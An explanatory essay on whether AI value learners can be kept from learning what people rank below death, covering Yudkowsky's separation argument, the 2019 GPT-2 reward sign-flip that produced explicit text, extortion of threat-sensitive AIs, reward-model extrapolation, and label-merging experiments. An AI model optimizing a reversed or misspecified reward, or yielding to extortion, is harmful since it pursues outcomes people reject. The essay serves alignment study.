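# Keeping an AI from learning what people disvalue: what can be withheld, erased or inferred

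## Why anyone would want an AI not to know what people dread

Value learning tries to have an AI system infer what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that programmers don't have to write it all in by hand. This is attractive because nobody has a complete list of what people care about. But people care about much more than they can show through their actions, so the system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the value generalization problem.

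An AI system that learns what people want will presumably also learn what they want to avoid. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend, consider it hazardous for a system to know which outcomes people would rank below death, such as endless torture. They have asked whether designers could keep that knowledge from the system.

A value function, V, gives every outcome a number for how good people consider it. For example, V might give a good life 10, a painless death 0 and endless torture −1,000. The reverse function, −V, ranks the same outcomes in the opposite order, with torture at the top at 1,000 and the good life at the bottom at −10. Getting −V from V requires only a change of sign, with no new information. The outcome that maximises −V is the one that minimises V, so a full description of what people want is also a full description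 of what they dread.

A system can hold such a description without acting on it. Its world model is what it believes about the world, and its objective is what it acts to bring about. A historian of medieval punishment, for example, knows a lot about torture without wanting anyone to be tortured. In an AI, the difference between "dead" and "worse than dead" can be in the world model, the objective or both, and failing to specify which causes a good deal of confusion about what to withhold.

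In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights. The model gets most of its knowledge of the world from this stage. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on much less material to change how it behaves. Many use a reward model for this, a separate network trained on people's judgements to predict how highly a person would rate a piece of text. The language model then learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to write text that scores well. Preferences also enter training in other ways. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, lists training on rankings and comparisons and methods that embed preferences in the model directly, and notes that the preferences may come from another language model. A reward model is about the closest thing in ordinary use to an explicit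 V, though it is partial and rough.

### The argument for keeping a distance

In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that the design of any advanced AI should be far, in the space of possible designs, from every design that would bring about a "fate worse than death". He calls such a fate a hyperexistential risk, meaning an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal.

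His thought experiment supposes that designers have written V exactly into a first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with broad ability across most intellectual tasks), which nobody has done, but are not certain that it will act on V as they intend. A cosmic ray then flips a bit, or a programmer makes a mistake, and the system maximises −V. Because V was represented exactly, its reversal is exact too, and the system pursues the worst possible outcome by human standards. Reversing a cruder description of human values would more likely have led to an outcome that was lethal but no worse.

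Extortion can happen without such a sign error. Suppose the system pursues V faithfully but its designers have not made it immune to threats. Another agent that wants something from it will look for the threat that moves it most, which is to bring about the outcome with the lowest value under V. The system's aversion to that outcome therefore gives the other agent a reason to prepare it, and some extortionists carry out their threats.

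Yudkowsky concludes that an early AGI should not contain an explicit representation of complete human values, least of all the parts of V that pick out things people dislike more than death. He has in mind the kind of system that Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with much material on alignment, including the 2017 essay). A task-directed AGI follows a series of human orders, each of them achievable with a bounded amount of effort, whereas a "sovereign" AGI would pursue long-term goals on its own. An adequate description of "cure cancer", with no dead patients and no other side effects, is hard to write, but it may be much simpler than a description of everything people value. If the system also confines its side effects to those its operators have approved, it can avoid atrocities without containing any description of them. Yudkowsky argues that if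 the sign of its objective were flipped, the new objective would not identify anything that people would consider worse than paperclips.

Leaving V out and giving the system the goal of learning all human values for itself fails for the same reason, since whatever suffices to identify V also suffices to identify its minima. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a narrower alternative. A narrow learner infers, for example, that its user is trying to schedule an appointment, while an ambitious one learns preferences over outcomes so distant that it could go on pursuing them after the user's death. The narrow learner has little need to know which outcomes V ranks lowest.

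People disagree about whether a useful system can stay that ignorant. One participant in the discussion under Arbital's page on task-directed AGI doubted that a system could carry out instructions without predicting its user well. This critic thought that following an order like "do no harm" would require predicting what the user would call harm. The reply was that a cautious, low-impact system might make a burrito on request without being able to predict what people would think of AI burrito-making in the long run, and that such a system is plausibly much easier to build than one that fully covers human judgement. Neither side had experimental evidence. If the critic is right, the ignorance that Yudkowsky recommends makes the system much less useful.

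Another reason Yudkowsky thinks the precaution is practical is that outcomes worse than death are a narrow target. He argues that any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it, whatever design is chosen. Designers can only prevent the errors that lead from one to the other, just as calculator makers don't worry that a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is close to one that gets −34. Most simple objectives, pursued to the limit, would kill everybody as a side effect. To produce something worse, an AGI has to seek or single out particular regions of very low value. Those regions are small, so designers can stay much further from them than from extinction, and because the stakes are so high, he thinks even a tiny reduction in the probability of reaching them is worth having.

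Yudkowsky hedges the claim himself ("at least it seems this way and we sure hope so"), and others don't share it. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) argues that risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale are comparable to extinction risks in both probability and severity. An AI with no description of what people dread could presumably still cause suffering while pursuing some other goal, and distance from −V offers little protection against that. The "near miss" scenarios on the website Reducing Suffering are closer to Yudkowsky's worry. In these scenarios, designers get alignment mostly right, but a small error leads to suffering on a vast scale. The sign flip is a very clear example of a near miss.

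### The night GPT-2 learned the wrong sign

Two years after Yudkowsky's essay, a sign flip happened at the AI company OpenAI, on a small scale and with nothing at stake. It happened during the work reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which adapted GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to human taste. In one task, the model had to continue a passage from a novel in a "positive and happy" way. Paid labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model r to these choices, so that the chosen continuation would tend to score highest of the four, and then trained GPT-2 to score well.

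Score alone makes a poor target, because a language model soon finds strings of words that please the reward model and mean nothing. When the team left out the safeguard against this in a test with an automatic sentiment score, they got text along the lines of "flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the original model's idea of normal text. If π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation y after a passage x, and ρ the probability that the original model gives it, the full reward is

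R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where β sets how heavily the drift counts. Averaged over the model's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

On the happiness task, human judges preferred the model tuned with 5,000 comparisons to the untuned one 88 per cent of the time. Given a prompt in which three people walk up to the counter of a police station, the tuned model described a constable who stood up and smiled, obviously pleased to see them.

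Then a reorganisation of the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing all of R gives −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards the model for unpleasant text and also for drifting away from normal language. That normally ends in gibberish, which a developer notices at once. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals cancelled for the penalty, so it still kept the model's English fluent, while r remained reversed. (OpenAI has not revealed the exact fault. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of a popular video about the incident, includes a guess that one minus sign was deleted from code that both parts used.) Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative, however cheerful. Ziegler and colleagues report that the model quickly learned to write only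 sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening.

The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only once training had finished. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), describes the output as "not gibberish but maximally bad". It suggests a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, so that a labeller who sees a training run going wrong can halt it.

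The incident is old, and GPT-2 is tiny beside current systems, but the case remains useful because the fault was ordinary and the mechanism was close to the one Yudkowsky had described. The reward model was good enough to steer the text towards what labellers liked, so when reversed it could steer the text towards something they had been told to reject. "Maximally bad" is an overstatement, though. Training pushed the model towards whatever scored worst with a narrow reward model, and explicit prose is some way from the worst thing people can imagine. For the reversed system to find the true minimum of V, the reward would have had to describe V far better than this one did.

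A forum thread, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, discussed whether the incident was alarming. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI had switched the system off, and estimated a chance of less than one in a million that a blank-slate AI trained on a reversed objective would kill everybody before anyone noticed. The commenter made an exception for a system that already knows a great deal about the world and is then given a goal as literal code, but doubted that anyone would build AGI that way. Others thought one in a million was still far too high for an outcome this bad, and one noted that the error had already happened once, at a major company.

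Half of that exception now describes normal practice, since language models already know an enormous amount when fine-tuning begins. The other half fits them badly, because their goals emerge gradually during training and developers can look at samples along the way. A crude sign flip in a training run therefore looks like one of the easier faults to catch. The stronger reason for concern is the general one, that a learned objective is so close to its opposite.

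### Learning the one without the other

The last commenter on Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* finds it hard to picture any method of learning what people value that doesn't reveal just as much about what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. To find out whether somebody values eating a cheeseburger, a learner has to compare eating it with not eating it, and to find out whether they value being free of pain, it has to compare that with being in pain. The commenter asks whether the learner is supposed never to produce the information about disvalue, or to produce it but be forbidden to store it, or whether this is still an open problem.

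The GPT-2 work supports the commenter's practical point. Ziegler and colleagues first asked people for absolute scores, but switched to comparisons because people could not score consistently. Each time people chose the best continuation, they also rejected three others. Yudkowsky's essay offers a partial answer: labellers could put the same "bad" label on death and on everything worse, though he grants that this might not keep the true V out.

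"Not knowing" can mean several things, and a ban could apply to any of four. One example of what people disvalue appears in the documents many sign to refuse resuscitation or tube feeding if they end up in a particular condition. A reader can reasonably conclude that they would rather die than live in that condition.

- The evidence. Designers could remove such documents, and whatever resembles them, from everything the system sees. The ban then depends on their having recognised all of it.
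- The inference. A system that has never met one of these documents might still work out the preference from hospice guidelines or from debates over assisted dying. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* argues that an AI can infer human values from other values as well as from behaviour, and offers this as good news for value learning. For anyone trying to hold a value back, it is a leak. To stop it, designers would have to block a line of reasoning, which is a stranger undertaking than withholding a document.
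- The stored result. Once the system has drawn the conclusion, it may persist in the weights or in a memory file, and designers could try to delete it. If the premises are still there, the deletion lasts until the system draws the conclusion again.
- The use as a goal. Designers could let the system know perfectly well which conditions people rank below death, and see to it that nothing in its objective refers to the difference.

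The commenter's first two options cover the evidence, the inference and the stored result, but oddly not the use of that result as a goal, which is where both of Yudkowsky's dangers arise. If the objective doesn't refer to outcomes worse than death, reversing it won't make the system search for them, however much its world model contains. An extortionist also gains nothing by threatening the system with an outcome that its objective doesn't penalize.

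Read strictly, the 2017 argument supports a ban on the goal but not on the knowledge. Extending the ban to knowledge rests on a suspicion that the two are not well separated. An objective such as "give people what they want" doesn't list what people dread, but it refers to whatever the world model holds about their wants, and a reversed version of the objective would draw on all of that. Yudkowsky returned to the theme years later in a piece of fiction that a reader reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. In it, a system that maximises people's true values is close to being one that minimises them, "because it knows how to do that and lacks only the putative desire".

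Ziegler and colleagues built their reward model for GPT-2 from a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so from the start the objective could draw on every distinction the network had learned in pretraining. Pretraining covers a large share of what people have written, including refusals of treatment, hospice guidelines and a great deal of fiction about fates worse than death. The model learns from this text long before developers give it an objective. Withholding evidence of what people dread from such a system therefore has to start with the pretraining data.

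## What lessons about good outcomes reveal about bad ones

A learner can pick up what people dread from pretraining text and also from people's later judgements of its outputs. Those judgements carry information about bad outcomes even when the judges mean to teach only what is good. It helps to start with a learner that has read nothing, to see how much the judgements reveal by themselves.

Developers usually collect judgements as comparisons. As Christian, Kirk and colleagues describe in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), a labeller sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The reward model gives every answer a single number, r, and training adjusts the model until its numbers make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability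 that someone prefers a to b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if the first answer scores 2 points higher, it is 88 per cent. Adding 100 to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. The scores therefore have no natural zero, so "worse than death" can only mean "scores lower than death" in a model of this kind.

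Suppose every labeller answers backwards. The probability of choosing a over b becomes 1 − P = 1 / (1 + exp(r(a) − r(b))), which is the original formula with −r in place of r. So if r is the best fit to the honest answers, −r is the best fit to the reversed ones, and it fits exactly as well. A reward model that can represent r can usually represent −r too, by changing the sign of its last layer. A labeller who prefers a warm room to a freezing one therefore teaches the learner as much about making people miserable as about making them comfortable.

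Picking the best of more than two options reveals slightly less about the worst options than about the best. When labellers picked the best of four GPT-2 continuations, they did not rank the other three. A designer could use this to limit what the learner finds out about bad outcomes, but only by never showing labellers four bad options at once, because picking the least bad would reveal a preference among them.

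### Which end is up

A learner that watches what people do, instead of asking them to compare, faces the same symmetry in a harsher form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is whatever turns wants into actions, biases included. Together they produce a policy π, the person's behaviour in every situation:

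p(R) = π

The learner sees π and tries to work out R. Armstrong and Mindermann generously let it know π perfectly. They then define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Applying −p to −R reverses the sign twice, so

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who drinks coffee every morning may like coffee and be good at getting what they like, or they may loathe it and reliably do the opposite of what would please them. Both explanations predict the same behavior, so watching the person for longer doesn't show which is right.

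The second account sounds absurd, but a preference for simple explanations does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only two minus signs, so the shortest programs for the two pairs differ in length by at most a small constant.

Some of the simplest accounts are worse than either. In one, the person wants nothing and just has the policy π built in. In another, the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a full proof, that any account people would recognise as sensible is longer than these, because it has to separate wants from mistakes in detail. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for goods, and a sensible account would have to explain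 why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Without an assumption about how rational people are, a system acting on its best guess can't rule out a loss at least half as bad as the worst possible.

The result depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, since somebody could rig a language so that the sensible account is a single character. Rohin Shah, introducing an informal version by Armstrong on the forum LessWrong, finds the proof suggestive but adds that it doesn't clearly carry over to the simplicity penalties that machine learning uses. In the comments, one reader described picking up a knife in the kitchen that morning and making a sandwich, and thought this single observation was enough to rule out the theory that they had wanted to stab themselves. Armstrong replied that ruling out any particular rival theory is easy and takes at most one bit of information,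 but that there are a great many rivals.

Recovering R in full seems to be a different problem from choosing between R and −R. Full recovery requires many of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as rational that no observation can supply. Only one is needed to choose between R and −R, namely that people mostly avoid what they don't want, and the sandwich argument already relies on it.

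The Bradley–Terry formula also relies on the assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them. It is the two-option case of noisy rationality, a common model in this field in which people choose each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Someone who assumed instead that people tend to choose what is worse for them would infer −r from the same answers.

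A learner therefore gets an axis from the answers, and one more bit determines which end of it is good. That bit was wrong in the GPT-2 run. Withholding the bit wouldn't protect anybody, because a learner that has the axis but not the direction is useless as an assistant and has still narrowed the worst outcome down to one of two candidates.

### Scores for outcomes nobody rated

So far the learner has only ranked what people showed it. Labellers who want to keep it from learning what people disvalue might therefore compare only ordinary situations.

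Suppose outcomes have two measurable features, comfort and pain, and that people's real scores are comfort − 2 × pain. Comfort runs from 0 to 10 in the comparisons, and pain never exceeds 1, about the level of a bad headache. Between a comfort of 3 without pain and a comfort of 4 with a pain of 1, the scores are 3 and 2, so people choose the first about 73 per cent of the time. Between a comfort of 3 without pain and a comfort of 5 with a pain of 1 they split evenly, which is how the learner finds out that a unit of pain cancels two units of comfort. With enough answers it fits

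r = comfort − 2 × pain

The lowest score in the model's lessons was −2. The model scores a pain of 1,000 with no comfort at −2,000, although nobody rated or mentioned such a case. If it had estimated the slope as 1.9 instead of 2, the score would be −1,900, still far below everything else.

The score comes partly from the data and partly from the learner's assumption that the pattern continues. A lookup table makes no such assumption. It stores only the rated cases and their scores, so it can't score a pain of 1,000, as intended. But it also can't score a comfort of 3.5 unless somebody rated one.

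A more serious candidate is a learner that gives each situation the score of the nearest rated case. It does passably well on ordinary situations and scores a pain of 1,000 at −2, the same as the headache. But it needs a rated case close to every situation it will have to score, which is feasible when situations have two features and hopeless with the number needed to describe a real one. Developers want learners that generalise, and a learner that generalises well enough to be useful will usually reveal something about outcomes worse than any in its data.

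The learned function r may be wrong about cases unlike those in training. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour for an AI to maximise, lists this problem, known as distributional shift, among the practical problems that can make the learned function invalid. For example, people's aversion to pain might level off somewhere above 1, or it might grow faster than a straight line. But even if r is badly wrong about how strong the aversion is, it can still rank levels of pain correctly, and a system that maximised −r would need only that ranking to push pain as high as it could.

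There is also a way down the scale that doesn't involve pain at all. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* treats the value of an outcome o as whatever it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to other things people value. For one such thing, x, the paper's formula simplifies to

[V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

Suppose all a learner knows about people's values is that they put health 100 points above sickness. If an unfamiliar disaster would cut somebody's chance of staying healthy from 90 to 10 per cent, the learner can score it at 100 × (0.1 − 0.9), or −80. It can infer that the disaster is bad from a lesson about health because it can predict what the disaster would do. Similarly, the paper notes that anyone can tell a scorpion would be unwelcome in a stranger's bedroom without having seen the stranger run from one. These inferences require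 a good model of cause and effect, so the learner can make more of them as it becomes more capable.

### Where to put a floor

If scores run as low as −2,000, an obvious remedy is to set a floor, say at −10. Designers can apply it to the finished model's output or to the ratings the model learns from.

Clipping the output is simple. The trained model computes r as before, and a final operation replaces any value below −10 with −10. A pain of 5 and a pain of 1,000 then get the same score. But the model still computes the unclipped value, such as −2,000, just before that operation, so anyone who can read its internals or remove the operation can recover the full ranking.

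This is almost worthless as a limit on knowledge, but it works better as a limit on the objective, depending on where a fault occurs. The table gives the scores for outcomes without comfort as the model computes them, with the floor, and with a sign error before or after the floor is applied.

| Pain | Stored score | With the floor | Sign reversed after the floor | Sign reversed before the floor |
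|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | −100 | −10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | −2,000 | −10 | 10 | 2,000 |

If the error occurs after the floor is applied, the reversed objective reaches its maximum at a pain of 5, which is still bad, but the system has no reason to cause more. If the error occurs before, the floor limits the wrong end of the scale, and the system's score rises with pain without limit. Adding a ceiling at 10 would cover both cases, but it would also make the system indifferent among very good outcomes. The floor also helps against extortion, because a threat of 1,000 influences the system no more than a threat of 5.

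The alternative is to clip people's ratings before training, for example by changing every rating below −10 to −10. In the comfort-and-pain example, the lowest rating was −2, so clipping changes nothing and the learner still extrapolates to −2,000. Clipping affects what the learner picks up only if the training data includes ratings below −10. To keep the learner from ranking torture, designers would have to put torture into the training data and rate it −10.

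If they do that with enough cases, a learner restricted to straight lines can't fit the ratings, but a more flexible one will learn a score that falls to −10 and then stays flat, leaving no −2,000 to uncover. The network may well retain what is needed to reconstruct the ranking, because it still receives the amount of pain as an input and learned the slope from the milder cases. Someone could recover the ranking with a few honest ratings, or just by guessing that the slope continues, which takes more effort than deleting an operation, but not much more.

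### One label for death and everything worse

Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital sets a floor of this second kind without using numbers, by giving death and everything worse the same "bad" label. It labels milder harms separately, as consequences that the system should notice and describe to its operators. He claims only that this moves the design substantially further from the worst outcomes.

The scheme could fail because a network that sorts cases into categories normally gives each category a probability. From the milder examples, it may have learned that more suffering makes a harmful label more likely. It could then give a quiet death a 97 per cent chance of being "bad" and torture 99.9 per cent, though both carried the same label in training. A faulty system that searched for the outcome with the highest probability of being bad would pick torture. Designers could round the probabilities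 to a plain yes or no before anything else uses them, but this is output clipping again, because the network still produces the finer ranking before the rounding.

Whether a network trained with one label for death and torture still distinguishes them internally is an empirical question, but there was a reason to hope that it wouldn't. When training continues long after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples, its last-layer representations of examples with the same label tend to contract towards a single point. Researchers call this neural collapse. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that it also happens in networks that output numbers, and that the collapsed features keep the structure of the target numbers. If collapse were complete, the network trained with merged labels would represent death and torture identically, and one trained on ratings with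 a floor might represent everything at the floor identically.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained an image network, ResNet-18, on only the five merged labels. The network's representations first formed ten clusters that matched the content of the pictures, then drew together into five that matched the labels. Each of the five still contained two smaller clusters after 1,000 passes through the data.

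To measure how much had survived, Yang and colleagues had a clustering algorithm split each merged class in two without access to the original labels, then trained a simple classifier on the result. They told the algorithm how many classes to look for, and afterwards matched the clusters to the class names in whichever way scored best. The classifier sorted new pictures into the original ten classes with more than 93 per cent accuracy, about what the same network achieves when trained on all ten labels. Guessing within each pair would have been right about half the time.

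The separation appeared in ResNet and in another design, DenseNet, but not in a third, VGG, and its strength varied with the training settings. The network also separated merged classes less well when they were alike. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, officially grouped into twenty families of five. After training on the families alone, the network kept buses, trains and pickup trucks apart from bicycles and motorcycles, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. When Yang and colleagues merged the classes at random instead, the network kept them apart much better.

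Designers could use a single "bad" label to hide a distinction they don't want the learner to be able to draw. On this evidence, how well the label hides it depends on how different the cases look. A graveyard and a torture chamber have very little in common apart from the label, so they are probably like the airplanes and dogs. Two degrees of the same agony may be more like the crab and the lobster.

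Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) had found something similar on less tidy data in *No Subclass Left Behind*. A classifier can do well on average and fail badly on a subgroup that nobody labelled, and they wanted to find such subgroups automatically. They trained networks on coarse labels and then clustered the internal representations. The tasks were to tell land birds from water birds, with 95 per cent of each shown against its usual background; digits below 5 from the rest, with most of the 8s removed; faces with blond hair from others; and malignant skin lesions from benign ones.

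The table shows how well the best-matching cluster picked out each hidden subgroup. Precision is the share of the cluster that belonged to the subgroup, and recall is the share of the subgroup that ended up in the cluster.

| Hidden subgroup | Share of its labelled class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 8 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
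| Benign lesions photographed without a coloured patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Benign lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using features from a pretrained network | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The digit cluster reached these figures in 80 per cent of training runs, the biopsy cluster in 70 per cent, and the other clusters in all of them. Several of the precision figures are poor, so recovery was much weaker than on CIFAR-10. Rare subgroups are hard to isolate, and extreme outcomes would be rare in most training sets.

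The biopsy result is the most interesting for a designer who wants to hide something. The network had learned only the labels "benign" and "malignant", but in most runs it grouped together the benign lesions that doctors couldn't diagnose by eye. At least 77 per cent of the pictures in that cluster had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7 per cent in each of the other clusters.

Newer work mostly supports the same conclusion. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names. After extensive training, its representations preserved the variation within a species, in directions at right angles to those that separate species. The training method compares images with text instead of using a fixed set of output categories, which may be why the variation within a species didn't collapse.

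Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, used an even coarser signal. They sorted the photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, into between 2 and 64 broad groups and trained hundreds of networks from scratch on the groups alone. A label from eight groups carries at most 3 bits, against about 10 for the original classes. They then compared the networks' representations with about 4.7 million human similarity judgements, in each of which a participant picked the odd one out of three pictures. Networks trained on as few as eight groups matched these judgements better than the same network trained on all 1,000 classes, and the coarsely trained networks matched them better than every other model in the comparison, including far larger ones.

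A network can agree with people about which things are similar without recovering the 1,000 classes, and coarse training did reorganise the networks, separating the broad groups. The choice of groups mattered too. When Mehta and Bonner split the pictures by raw pixel values, the trained networks matched brain recordings less well than an untrained network did. The division into "harmless", "harmful" and "dead or worse" is presumably meaningful, like the ones that worked, so teaching it wouldn't necessarily leave the learner with a crude picture of the world.

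All these networks learned from pictures, and none had to rank anything. A network trained on merged labels can separate death and torture into different clusters without any indication of which one people would choose, so merging labels does withhold something. But it doesn't withhold much. If the answers are reliable, one comparison is enough to order two clusters, and at most seven are enough to order five. A careless labeller could supply these comparisons, or the system could infer them from clues elsewhere in what it sees.

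### When the learner has already read about it

Developers still usually build reward models from language models, as Ziegler and colleagues did. They do this because, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains, a language model already has the understanding of language needed to judge an answer. So the reward model already encodes the concept of torture before training on comparisons begins.

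Christian and colleagues examined ten such publicly available reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 words and word fragments, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave "LOVE" about 4.6 and "massacres" about −9.3. It is very unlikely that any labeller had compared those two as answers to that question. The model had learned from judgements on ordinary conversations, and what it had learned about language extended those judgements to cases nobody had judged, much as the slope did in the comfort-and-pain example.

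The bottom of the list is a poor guide to what people dread. The same model put "ransomware" slightly below "massacres", and "pathologist" almost level with "killers". Some models also marked down mentions of groups such as Jews and Black people, possibly a side effect of training them to avoid offence. Across the ten models, scores separated good answers more finely than bad ones, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to limit what models learn about what people disvalue. But when Christian and colleagues changed to a negatively worded question, the models became more sensitive to differences among negative words than among positive ones, so how finely they separate bad answers evidently depends partly on the question.

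Labels only partly determine a pretrained learner's values, because some of its preferences exist before anyone has labelled anything. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences between what reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured and what those built on Google's Gemma favoured. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data. They could also derive usable reward scores directly from the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to words, and these scores showed the same pattern of bias.

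*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, makes a stronger claim. It reports a proof that any language model trained to predict the next word already contains a general reward model. The proof treats the model's raw score for each possible next word as the total future reward that an expert writer would expect from choosing it, and derives the reward from these scores. This holds only if the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. Much of what people write does not meet that condition, so the theorem describes an ideal case. It also relies on the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann said was unavoidable. We get R from the text by assuming that the writers are experts at getting what they want, and would get −R by assuming that they are experts at getting the opposite of what they want.

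Pretraining can also weaken the case for merged labels. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered the features a network had learned from coarse labels, precision for blond men was 0.14. It rose to 0.93 when they used features from a network pretrained on a very large image collection. Those features weren't learned from the coarse labels, so merging the labels couldn't blur them. On the researchers' other datasets, however, the features learned from the labels worked better.

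A language model trained on hospice guidelines and prison memoirs learns to distinguish death from torture. If a labeller later marks both with the same word, the shared label can keep the objective from ranking them, provided designers also deal with differences in the model's confidence. But fine-tuning on that label creates little pressure to remove the distinction from the model.

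## How the learner's computing power decides what is hidden from it

Designers who want to keep a learner from distinguishing death from something worse would first ask whether the training data reveal the difference. The answer can be yes for a reader with unlimited computing power and no for a reader with only as much as the actual learner. For example, a reader with unlimited computing power could learn everything in an encrypted hospital record, while a nurse without the key could learn nothing from it.

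### What data contain and what a reader can use

Classical information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. It measures uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss for someone who hasn't seen the result. The mutual information between X and Y is how many bits of uncertainty about Y a reader loses, on average, by seeing X and making the best possible use of it.

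Suppose half the patients on a ward would rather die than live on a ventilator, and each has filled in a form stating their preference. Before reading a patient's form, a doctor has 1 bit of uncertainty about what the patient wants. If the forms are always right, reading one removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the form and the patient's preference is 1 bit. If the forms are right 90 per cent of the time, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

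Now suppose the hospital encrypts the forms. The mutual information stays the same, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the encryption. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) start from a similar case, in which someone intercepts an opponent's encrypted messages. They propose a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute.

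Let F be the family of predictors a reader can use, such as all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor gives probabilities for Y, and its error on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the truth. Giving the truth 50 per cent costs 1 bit, and giving it 99 per cent costs about 0.01. H_F(Y) is the lowest average error that predictors in F can achieve without seeing X, and H_F(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve with it. The usable information is the difference:

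I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

This equals Shannon's mutual information if F contains every possible predictor. For the encrypted forms, it is about zero if F contains only the predictors the doctor can use without the key. Averaged over all cases, it is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require every family to include the option of ignoring the data. But it can be negative for a single case, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out. For example, a patient may have ticked the wrong box and misled a doctor who would have done better by guessing.

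### Two bits and a hidden third

The two measures can diverge widely even in a small example. Suppose A and B are the results of two fair coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match.

| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who knows only A or only B, whatever its value, still has only a 50% chance of guessing Y. Each bit alone has no mutual information with Y, so even a reader with unlimited computing power can't learn anything about Y from it. A and B together determine Y, so the pair has 1 bit of mutual information with Y.

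A pollster could use this to hide answers. She asks people whether they would rather die than live in some condition, tosses a coin for each person, reverses the recorded answer if it lands heads, and keeps the tosses in a separate file. Either file alone is random noise, but anyone with both can read every answer. A filter that checked each file separately would let both through.

A linear predictor given A and B computes a score aA + bB + c and turns higher scores into higher probabilities that Y is 1. The scores for the two cases where Y is 0 add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores for the two cases where Y is 1. The predictor therefore can't raise the total score where Y is 1 without raising it equally where Y is 0, so it does best by giving every case a probability of 50 per cent. Its error stays at 1 bit, so the usable information is 0.

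A two-layer neural network can do better with only two hidden units. One computes A + B, and the other computes A + B − 1 or 0, whichever is larger. Subtracting twice the second result from the first gives Y, which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows of the table. The network can turn this into predictions arbitrarily close to certainty, so the usable information for this family is 1 bit.

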